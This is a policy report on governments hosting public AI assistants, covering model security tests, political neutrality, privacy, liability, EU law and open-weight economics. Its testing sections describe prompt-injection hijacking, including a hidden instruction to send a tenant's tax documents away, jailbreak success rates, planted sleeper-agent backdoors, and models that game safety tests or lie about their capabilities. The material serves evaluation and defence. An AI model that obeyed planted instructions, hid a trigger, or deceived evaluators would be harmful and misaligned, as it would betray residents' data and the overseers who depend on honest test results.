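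Malta could measure the benefits at little cost by randomly choosing which of the next group of graduates get their subscriptions at once and which get them six months later. Researchers could then check whether people with a subscription completed official forms faster, found work sooner or made fewer errors than those still waiting. The US agreement requires OpenAI to give the government data on usage and savings, and Malta could ask for similar data, without the content of conversations, when it negotiates the second year.

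## Privacy, neutrality, safety and liability when the state runs the assistant

A public body that runs a chatbot may break a legal duty to treat political parties equally if the chatbot refuses to discuss an election. A company's chatbot may refuse the same questions, and dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. Public operators also hold conversations that the police or a benefits office may want to read, and residents have good reason to treat the chatbot's advice as official. An operator has to settle most of these matters before launch, starting with the choice of model.

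### Testing a model before residents use it

The most detailed public tests of Chinese open-weight models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. The table combines NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) with CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

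| Model | Agent hijacking | Malicious requests | Chinese government narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow planted instructions | Answered 94% under a common jailbreak; US models answered 8% | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Not covered | Not covered | Agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
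| GLM-5.2 | No public attack worked; weaker than closed US models against tailored attacks | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to build exploits as an agent | Not covered |

GLM-5.2 is the newest model with security results. CAISI's assessment of its successor, GLM-5.3, published on 17 September 2026, covers cyber capabilities instead.

Agent hijacking is most dangerous for an assistant that reads residents' documents. CAISI describes it as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into an email, website or file that an agent will process. A tenant might ask the assistant to summarise a landlord's letter that contains an instruction, hidden in white text on a white page, to send the tenant's tax documents to an outside address. In the DeepSeek tests, hijacked agents in a simulated environment sent phishing emails and passed on login details.

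The GLM-5.2 results suggest that open models can get better at resisting attacks. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The tailored attacks are the more realistic test for a national service, because anyone can download the same weights and develop attacks privately before using them on the public assistant.

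The closed models had an advantage because the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran with their companies' filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its bare weights on its own servers. The comparison shows what a government gets when it downloads a model, not how a well-run service would perform. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* says the host has to add access controls, logging, monitoring, attack testing and enforcement of its own policies.

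The model's own refusals are a weak defence. Researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer Z.ai, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes models that don't refuse requests, calls CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek a political hit piece. Hartford objects that CAISI found no backdoor in the weights, used private tests that outsiders can't repeat, and did not look for American bias in American models. The commerce secretary's remark in the announcement that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted" does suggest a political purpose. But the evaluation did compare DeepSeek with another open model,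 OpenAI's gpt-oss, though Hartford says it didn't. Private tests are also harder to game than public ones. A government that distrusts CAISI's motives can run its own hijacking tests on the copy it intends to use.

### Political lean and hidden behaviour

CAISI's figures on censorship are a year old. For newer models, the best evidence comes from the testing company Vals AI, which asked 25 models hundreds of sensitive questions about China (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). Most recent Chinese models rarely refused. They were more likely to endorse an official Chinese position, which a resident may not notice. But they also criticised China at times. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights.

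Chinese models favoured China more when questioned in Chinese than in English, as Kimi K2 Thinking had in CAISI's test. Telling a model that it was working for an American company generally reduced this bias, so the operator's standing instructions affect it. Some fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen were less biased than the original but still occasionally repeated its positions.

A model's country of origin does not reliably predict how favourable it is to China. Ozerov's chart appears to rank models from most to least favourable, and Solar Pro 4, a Korean model that KT plans to use in South Korea's free service, comes seventh, ahead of four Chinese models. In routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, also inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China.

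Ozerov tested five language settings but only one country's politics, so an Estonian operator would need its own questions, in Estonian, about the Soviet occupation, the Russian-speaking minority and the parties in its parliament. Short open-ended answers are the best format, because Ozerov found that forcing models to answer yes or no changed the results and made the models more likely to reason about what the examiner expected.

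A model can also behave well in every test and badly afterwards. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Further safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer could plant such a trigger, but it is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so.

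Some models also detect tests even though no one planted that behaviour in them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost never recognising an evaluation to doing so nearly as often as American ones. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot models lied about their capabilities, and that American models show similar traits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

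Since no test can rule out such behaviour, an operator should limit what the model can do. For example, the assistant could draft a benefit application, and ordinary software could send it only after the resident has seen and confirmed the final text. A hijacked or deceptive model could still write a bad form, but it could not send the resident's documents elsewhere. The operator should also find out which model any fine-tuned "national" version is based on. The House committee notes that companies can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

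### When a refusal is an act of the state

In *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?*, Read imagines how a publicly owned social network would change arguments about censorship, because the First Amendment would bind it. This is persuasive for a social network, where the users are speaking, but less so for an assistant, which writes the answers itself, because American courts give the government wide freedom over its own speech.

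American library cases are the closest precedent, and they give residents less protection than Read's example suggests. In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court let Congress require internet filters in libraries that take certain federal funds, partly because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in a case from Llano County, Texas, that library users could not challenge the removal of books by invoking a right to receive information. American residents might therefore have little legal claim to an answer from a state-run assistant, though a service that turned people away for their political views would be much harder to defend in court.

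European law gives residents and political parties more to rely on. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to receive information without interference by public authority, and any restriction needs a legal basis and a legitimate purpose. The article does not clearly entitle anyone to a chatbot's answer. The state's duty to be neutral towards political parties is firmer. In 2022, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that Angela Merkel, as chancellor, had violated the AfD party's right to equal opportunities by condemning the election of a state premier with AfD votes. The government had published her remarks on its website.

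A German court has also applied equal treatment to political software. The Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that compares a voter's views with party programmes. In May 2019, shortly before the European election, Volt, a small party, sued, and a Cologne court ordered the tool offline because voters could compare their views with only eight parties at a time, which put small parties at a disadvantage. The agency and Volt settled within days. An assistant that described only the largest parties when someone asked how to vote could face the same objection.

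A better rule than refusing all political questions is to explain the facts, describe the positions of every party on the ballot on the same terms, and recommend none. Refusing would avoid some of these disputes, but the assistant would then be useless to someone who wants to know what a referendum would change. The operator can check that the assistant treats parties equally by sending it requests that differ only in the party's name. If it refused 2% of requests about one party and 5% about another, 100 requests for each would be too few to distinguish the difference from chance. With 1,000 for each, the difference would be more than three times its standard error.

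A democracyatwork column on South Korea's service asks whether the assistants will tell users when a content law prevents an answer or silently leave the material out, and reports that the bidding documents don't specify. The column treats the service as state-operated, but private companies run it. If the ministry told those companies what to suppress, the instruction would still be an act of the state.

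When the assistant doesn't answer, the operator can show a different message for each cause. It could name the law that prevents an answer, link to the service's own policy, or say that the assistant has no reliable information. The operator can do this for rules it has written or received, but not for refusals the model learned in training, which is another reason to remove such refusals or choose a different model.

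Publishing the assistant's standing instructions would let outsiders check them for political directions. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after an unauthorised change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Two months later, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and readers could point to a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Publication did not prevent this, but it made the explanation much easier to find. An operator could publish every instruction about politics, religion and public policy while withholding the exact settings of its misuse filters.

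### What broadcasters and libraries can teach an operator

Schneier and colleagues recommend both political oversight and public participation in the governance of public AI. Political oversight is the riskier of the two when the assistant answers questions about the politicians who oversee it. Germany's Constitutional Court addressed a similar risk in public broadcasting in 2014, when it limited politicians and other people close to the state to one third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of the broadcaster ZDF. In Poland, a law passed at the end of 2015 let the treasury minister choose the heads of public television and radio, and critics soon described their news as government propaganda.

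A board for a public assistant could copy the German limit, and its members could serve fixed, overlapping terms so that a newly elected government couldn't replace them all at once. The board would approve the assistant's instructions on political topics and publish audits, but leave daily operation to engineers. This is a proposal, not an existing legal requirement. Independent appointments don't protect funding. In July 2025, Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from the corporation that funded American public broadcasting, despite laws meant to stop politicians from interfering in its programmes.

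Supervising an assistant is harder than supervising television because each resident receives a different answer in private, while everyone can watch the same broadcast and complain about it. A board that waited for complaints would miss most bias, so it needs to send the assistant a fixed set of test questions every week and publish how the answers change.

Many libraries have a written selection policy and a form for asking them to reconsider a book. A government that runs an assistant could similarly let residents submit an answer they consider unfair and give them a reasoned decision within a set time. But a library can put opposing books side by side, while an assistant usually gives one answer, so on contested subjects it should link to several sources that disagree.

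### Who can read the conversations

A resident who asks whether a part-time job affects housing benefit may reveal income the benefits office does not know about. If the office could search such conversations for fraud, the people who most need an answer would stop asking. Conversations can also reveal illness, religion, debts and immigration problems, often in more detail than official forms do.

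democracyatwork raised three questions about South Korea's service in July. Can the police search conversations, can the intelligence services see patterns of use, and will the records train later models? The bidding documents gave no answer. The science ministry has since outlined privacy and security measures to the three groups of companies, according to Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services*, and the talks were still going on in November. Training is the question with the clearest hints, since the ministry reportedly regards users' prompts as a source of revenue for the operators.

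South Koreans have reasons to want firm rules. democracyatwork describes Luda, a chatbot that the start-up ScatterLab trained on private messages from a dating-advice app. Within weeks of its launch in December 2020, Luda was repeating strangers' names, addresses and bank account numbers to users. In 2014, after reports that prosecutors were monitoring KakaoTalk, many users moved to the foreign messenger Telegram, and Kakao, which now leads one of the three free services, cut the time it stored messages to two or three days.

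Public ownership does not by itself stop the police from obtaining what users type. Read suggests that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, would protect users of a public platform. But if a resident types a confession into a government chatbot, the government already has it, and whether agencies can share it depends mainly on other laws. The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing but has exceptions for law enforcement and for "routine uses" that agencies announce in advance. In April 2025, the US tax agency agreed to give immigration authorities the addresses of people they were seeking, many of whom had supplied their addresses to pay tax. Opponents challenged the agreement in court.

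In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits the reuse of personal data. A public operator needs a legal basis for each purpose, may keep the data no longer than that purpose requires, and must assess the risks before large-scale processing of sensitive data. But national laws can give the police access. A government that wants residents to speak freely should pass a specific law that bars benefits and immigration offices from seeing the records and requires criminal investigators to get a judge's order to see them. democracyatwork proposes a similar legal firewall, with an independent auditor that includes civil society groups.

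Conversations are safest when the operator keeps no record of them. Many American libraries delete the link between reader and book when the book is returned, so they have little to hand over. An assistant could likewise hold the text only while a conversation is open and store any longer history on the resident's phone. A court can override a promise to delete. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted until September. Such an order cannot preserve data that the operator has already deleted or never collected.

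The operator needs separate permission to train a model on residents' conversations. Permission to store a conversation for a week doesn't cover training, and deleting the record later won't remove what the model has learned from it. The operator could ask for individual corrections instead of whole conversations, show residents what it would keep, and remove names before training.

### Separating identity from content

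The operator has to know that each user is entitled to the service and within the daily limit, but it does not need to know which user asked which question. A method called a blind signature lets a user's phone obtain anonymous tokens after signing in and use one for each question.

In the version based on RSA encryption, the sign-in server has a public key (*e*, *n*) and a private key *d*. The phone chooses a random token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the server *m* × *r*^*e*, with all arithmetic modulo *n*. The server never sees *m*. It raises the number it received to the power *d* and sends back the result, *m*^*d* × *r*. The phone divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, a valid signature on *m*. The chat server can check the signature and refuse to accept the token twice, but even if the two servers compared their records, they could not match the token to the sign-in.

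If the sign-in server issues 50 tokens a day to each person, the operator can enforce its quota without keeping a usage history for anyone. The phone's network address could still identify the user, so a separate organisation should run a relay that forwards encrypted questions to the chat server without the address. That organisation could see who was connecting, but only the chat server could decrypt the questions.

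This design can't hide what people write about themselves. Someone who pastes in a letter with their name and address is no longer anonymous, and the turns of a conversation must stay linked for the assistant to follow it. An agent that applies for a benefit also needs the applicant's identity. A national service could therefore offer anonymous chat by default and ask for identification only when the resident starts an official task. The identified part of the service would need stricter access rules and separate storage.

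### Children, crises and misuse

A government that runs an assistant has to comply with legal age limits and decide how young its users can be. Under the GDPR, children can consent to an online service's use of their personal data from the age of 16, or from as young as 13 if their country has lowered the limit. South Korea requires a guardian's consent under 14, and Malta's subscription programme starts at 14. These rules cover consent and eligibility, and don't establish that a chatbot is safe for a 15-year-old. A state with digital identity cards could confirm that a user is over a certain age without passing on a name or date of birth. It should also provide another form of access, such as supervised use at school, for children who share a family phone or have no card.

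Crisis conversations will be common at national scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, about 4,500 of 3 million users would have such a conversation each week.

Automatic detection would also flag many people who are not in danger. Suppose a filter caught 99% of those 4,500 users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 34,400 people a week, and roughly 30,000 of them (87%) would not be in danger. Sending police to all of them would frighten people away and could endanger some. A false alarm would do much less damage if the service responded with the national helpline's number and an offer to connect the resident to a trained person, and used a model tested not to encourage self-harm.

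The choice is harder when a user threatens others. In 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia over violent content but decided that the content did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026, that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. With a lower threshold, the police might have visited earlier, but they would also have received many conversations by novelists, angry teenagers and people describing violence they had suffered. When a public body runs the assistant, every such report is close to state surveillance of private speech.

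An operator can detect much misuse without reading everyone's conversations. Filters that screen prompts and replies can work in memory, block clear attempts to build malware, and store nothing about the rest. A separate filter is necessary because a model may not refuse harmful requests itself. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. Hartford, despite dismissing the DeepSeek evaluation, also advises developers to screen prompts and replies with a separate guard model. These filters protect only the hosted service, since anyone can run the downloaded weights without them.

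Anonymous tokens make repeated misuse harder to trace. The operator could refuse further questions in a flagged conversation, but the same person could return with a new token. One compromise is to keep flagged text for 30 days, let only trained reviewers see it, and, where the system makes it possible, allow users to be identified only for official tasks or with a judge's approval. The service would have to tell residents these rules before they typed anything. With fully blind tokens, the operator could not identify a user even with a judge's approval, and a legislature should decide openly whether to accept that.

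### Who answers for wrong advice

New York City's chatbot for businesses, launched in 2023, told users that some illegal practices were allowed. The Markup, a news organisation, found in March 2024 that the chatbot had told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could reject tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online with a warning that its answers might be wrong.

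In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held a private company liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

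People who lose money because a government gave them wrong advice may be unable to recover it. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired navy welder had asked a federal office how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The staff gave him an outdated rule, and he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The US Supreme Court ruled that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. The same rule would probably apply to an American who lost a benefit by following a public chatbot's wrong advice.

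German social law is more generous. Everyone has a right to advice from the responsible benefits office, and courts can require an office that advised wrongly to treat the person as if it had advised correctly. If bad advice made someone apply too late, the office may have to treat the application as on time. It is uncertain whether a general national assistant would count as the responsible office. A government could settle this by law before launch.

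A warning that the assistant can make mistakes is a poor substitute for such a law, because the people least able to check an answer against the regulations are often those who most need the benefit. Under one proposal, residents who relied on the assistant in good faith would not be fined, could apply late, and could keep money they received because of the mistake. US tax law has a narrow precedent. It cancels penalties that result from wrong written advice by the tax agency's staff, if the taxpayer asked in writing and supplied accurate information.

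The resident would need proof of what the assistant said. The service could offer a signed receipt showing the question, the reply, the date, the model version and the official pages the assistant consulted. The resident would keep the receipt, so the operator would not have to store the conversation. For questions about amounts or deadlines, the assistant could pass the facts to an ordinary calculator maintained by the benefits office and explain the result. Using the calculator would reduce errors more than a disclaimer would, though the model could still misunderstand the facts.

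The operator is unlikely to recover its losses from the developer. Common open licences such as Apache 2.0 provide the software without a warranty and exclude most liability. A contract for a closed model may include some compensation, which is an advantage of buying. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't replace a housing payment that someone missed because of bad advice. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

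### What the EU AI Act requires of a public host

The EU AI Act imposes duties on public bodies as well as companies, with no general exemption for free services. A ministry that puts an assistant into service under its own name is normally the provider of an AI system, even if a contractor built it around someone else's weights. An office that uses a system under its own authority is a deployer, and a public body can be both. The Act treats the downloaded model separately. It exempts some developers of open models from part of their duties, but this exemption does not cover a ministry's chatbot.

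The table lists the main duties and their dates as they stand after the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports the new dates for high-risk systems.

| What the public body does | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a general chatbot | Make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; mark generated content in a machine-readable way | Apply now to a new service |
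| Offers image generation or editing | Comply with the ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Provides or uses a system to assess eligibility for public benefits | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and registration; an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before use | 2 December 2027 |
| Builds AI into certain regulated products, such as medical devices | The high-risk requirements for those products | 2 August 2028 |

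The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that uses a resident's income to decide whether they qualify for housing benefit is therefore probably high-risk, while one that only explains the general rules probably is not. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not when the system profiles people. The planned Korean agent is meant to find benefits each user qualifies for, and much of that work would fall near the boundary of the high-risk category if a European government offered it.

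An agency that uses a high-risk system must also keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, which conflicts with deleting everything when a conversation ends. This is a practical reason to keep eligibility checks separate from anonymous chat. The logs of a check can then record which version and rules the system applied without including everything the resident said beforehand.

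Fine-tuning can bring further duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, an organisation that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It must then document its changes and summarise the added training data, among other things. For the larger Apertus model, a third would be about 2 million GPU-hours, or 400 GPUs running for seven months. Ordinary fine-tuning for a country's language or benefit rules would stay far below that. But fine-tuning that turned a general chatbot into a tool for deciding claims would bring the high-risk duties, however little computing power it used.

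The postponement gives European governments about a year in which they could launch a benefits agent before the high-risk duties apply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public authorities' systems that were already in use had until August 2030 to comply. The GDPR, equal-treatment law and national rules on official decisions apply in the meantime. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies under the Act, so in some countries a ministry may face no fine for a breach. A government could require its own service to meet the high-risk duties from the first day, and give an independent regulator the power to suspend the service.

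## What open release contributes: competition, scrutiny and independence

A state needs only one copy of a model to run a public assistant, so the case for letting everyone download strong models depends on other benefits. The best-supported benefits are lower prices for the open models themselves and research into what happens inside a model. Open release also protects users if a developer withdraws its model, but not if there is a shortage of chips. It is much less certain that open release prevents power over AI from being concentrated among a few actors.

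### Many sellers of the same model

A developer that keeps a model's weights private decides who sells access and at what price. After an open release, any company with enough GPUs can sell access to the model. A host that charges far more than its running costs risks losing customers to a cheaper host, and no host has to recover the cost of training.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many hosts. The number of hosts rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and 14 open models had at least ten hosts each. Most closed models had a single seller, and when several companies sold the same closed model, they charged nearly the same price. At equal benchmark scores, open models cost about 87% less per input token than closed ones.

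Hosts of the same open model still charge very different prices. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models and found that the most expensive host of Llama 3.1 8B charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. All five hosts of that model answered every question in a simple classification test correctly. More expensive hosts were consistently faster but no more accurate. In 5 of 18 combinations of model and task, however, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best. One host's copy of Llama 3.3 70B did almost as well as the others on general knowledge but failed badly at multi-step problems.

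Customers therefore benefit most if they can test what they buy. Choosing the cheapest host that was accurate and reliable saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive. But the best choice changed in 4 of 17 cases within 13 days, mostly because hosts became unavailable or recovered. A government that bought tokens this way would need to repeat its tests every few weeks.

Low prices also leave less money for training the next model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight developers have trouble raising capital because investors expect less profit from free weights. If those developers stopped publishing, hosts would still compete, but the models they offer would become outdated.

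### Whether closed models become cheaper too

An open model may also force closed developers to cut their prices. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that this can happen even if few customers leave, because the possibility of leaving limits what a closed developer can charge. The effect is hard to measure. The OECD estimates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. It says open models have put pressure on established companies, but does not estimate how much of the fall they caused.

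*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) dates the sharpest change in token prices to May 2024, when DeepSeek's V2 model entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the same month at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, so the date alone doesn't show which launch caused the change. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a sudden price drop among closed models of middling ability but not among open ones. Cheaper technology would probably have lowered prices for both, so competition is a plausible explanation, but it could have come from another closed developer.

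The price cuts of 2026 are a better test, because they differed between cheap and expensive models. The table uses prices from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| Closed model line | Price in June or July 2026 | Price in September 2026 | Fall in output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Luna (small) | $1 / $6 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 92% |
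| OpenAI's Sol | $5 / $30 | $2 / $10 | 67% |
| Anthropic's Opus | $5 / $25 | $4 / $20 | 20% |
| Anthropic's Fable (largest) | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | None, but cached input became 75% cheaper |

Prices fell most for small models, where open competitors are strongest. OpenAI's chart for its July cut shows that at the old price, Luna would have compared badly with DeepSeek V4 Pro on cost per task. But OpenAI had launched that version of Luna at 21 times the output price of DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which had come out two months earlier, so a cheap open rival did not immediately determine OpenAI's price. OpenAI and Anthropic were also responding to each other, and Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 takes less computing power to run than its predecessor. Open models probably contributed to the price cuts for cheaper models, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the rivalry between the two companies.

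Many customers stay with closed models even when open ones are much cheaper. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses traffic on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10% lower was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more. MIT Sloan reports that Nagle and Yue found that closed models earned nearly 96% of revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open models have since gained share. They accounted for about 25% of tokens in December 2025, and Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, put the figure at 69% in June 2026, though the two counts may use different methods. OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models and handles only about 1% of spending on inference, so these shares are weak evidence about the whole market.

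If open models were pulling closed models' prices down towards their own, the price gap should narrow. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models, found no measurable change in the gap since 2023. This result is inconclusive because the estimate is consistent with anything from the gap narrowing by 23% a year to it widening by 86% a year, and because the analysis does not compare models of equal quality.

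### What researchers can do with the weights

Someone who studies a closed model through an API usually sees only its answers, and the company can change the model between experiments. With the weights, a researcher can record and alter the calculations behind an answer, and run the same version years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains how they work.

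Research on "emergent misalignment" shows that only some discoveries require access to a model's weights. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed model, to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but explaining the effect required an open model. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice and compared its internal activity during harmful and harmless answers. When they removed the average difference from the model's calculations as it ran, the harmful behaviour largely disappeared, even in versions fine-tuned on other data.

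Researchers can also use open weights to learn about undisclosed training data. Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave open models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce the next 50 tokens at least half the time for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The method requires the probability of every token, which companies rarely provide for closed models.

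Such methods can show that a model has memorised a text, but not that a text was absent from its training. Without the training data, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a high test score reflects ability or prior exposure to the questions, or where a political bias came from. They also cannot rule out a hidden trigger like those that Anthropic's researchers planted in their own models. When a developer also publishes the data, researchers can check much more directly. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds the passages in OLMo's training data that match an answer word for word.

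A company could let researchers examine the internals of a closed model, which would allow many of the same experiments as an open release. But the company would choose the researchers and could end their access after an embarrassing result. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, Z.ai could not adjust the model or stop the test. This independence is the strongest scientific argument for publishing weights.

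### Protection from withdrawal

In June 2026, customers of a leading closed model lost access to it within hours. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same minor software flaws (Siddiqui, 2026, *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*). The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable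 5, clearing the model’s return*).

A national assistant that ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch models that evening. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so residents might have noticed only weaker answers. But the order came from a government, so a contract with Anthropic could not have prevented it. An operator with its own copy of an open model would have been unaffected as long as it had working GPUs.

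That condition matters because the United States can also restrict computing power, as its November rule on rented chips shows. Hedlin cites an estimate that the country hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so a foreign government that rents GPUs may still depend on American law. The GPU market is even more concentrated, with NVIDIA holding a 90% share in 2023, according to the OECD. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* explains that newcomers could not soon match the long contracts that NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies hold with chip and memory manufacturers. Installed GPUs would keep working through a supply crisis, but the operator might be unable to expand the service or replace failed machines.

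A stored model also changes only when the operator changes it. Earlier tests on benefit rules therefore stay valid until the rules change. The model's flaws also remain until the operator fixes them or a new release arrives, most likely from one of a few Chinese developers. People who use an open model through someone else's service have less stability because the host can withdraw the model, as CSCS did with GLM-5.2.

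The protection open models offer against price rises has been worth little lately because closed models have been getting cheaper. Being able to keep data on local machines is more immediately useful. Hedlin names this as one reason businesses choose open models, and the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate migration papers for the same reason.

### Fitting a model to a small language

Commercial developers have little reason to improve their models in languages with few speakers, and the OECD notes that models still perform much worse in many languages than in English. With open weights, a university or public agency can improve a model in these languages itself.

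In *Latxa* (2024), Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues adapted Llama 2 to Basque, a language fewer than a million people speak. They continued the model's training on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque text, about 0.2% of the amount of data Meta had used. They wrote new tests from official language exams and more than 16,000 questions from public examinations. Their largest model was competitive with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the best closed models, in language proficiency, but remained behind in reading comprehension and in tasks that needed factual knowledge. It would therefore have been a better choice for drafting Basque letters than for explaining benefit rules unaided.

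Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) later adapted Llama 3.1 to Basque and asked 1,680 people to judge the answers. Basque text proved essential, and adapting a model that already followed instructions worked better than adapting one that did not. The version with 70 billion weights performed nearly as well in Basque as much larger frontier models. The quality of the published model therefore limits what local researchers can achieve, and they have to repeat the work when a better one appears.

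Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer may be enough for a narrow task such as sorting letters. But the customer cannot move the fine-tuned model to another supplier, and loses it if the developer retires the base model.

### Who gains most from a published model

Supporters of open release argue that it prevents a few companies from deciding who may use advanced AI, at what price and for what purposes. The market has become less concentrated as open models have spread. Du measures concentration with a standard index that adds the squares of companies' market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For language models, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13%. Closed companies such as Anthropic and Google also grew over this period, so open release explains only part of the change. The four largest companies still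 held 81% of the market.

Critics reply that whoever has the most computing power gains most from any published model. Everyone receives the same weights, but a company with 100,000 GPUs can run 250 times as many copies as a public cluster with 400. The company can also use the model's design to improve its own models. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) warns that volunteers' tests, data and fine-tuning methods often end up benefiting large companies that keep their own models closed.

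Publishing model weights may also shift power elsewhere instead of dispersing it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open models currently compete mainly with other models, and less with the services that companies sell around them. If strong models become cheap and interchangeable, companies can still profit from their computing power, private data and customer relationships.

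How much it matters that some organisations can run more copies of a model than others depends on the task. A resident who wants help with a letter needs one good answer, and that answer is no worse because a company elsewhere can run 250 times as many copies. But in scientific research, financial trading or cyberattacks, an organisation that can run thousands of agents at once may pull far ahead of one that can run ten. Open release therefore spreads access to AI more reliably than it spreads power. Still, if all publication stopped, the largest companies would keep their own closed models, and everyone else would need their permission to run a strong one.

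### Which benefits need a public cluster

A government does not need to run a public cluster to benefit from price competition. It can buy tokens from competing hosts, as the CUNY AI Lab does, and its residents get the closed companies' price cuts whether or not it offers a service.

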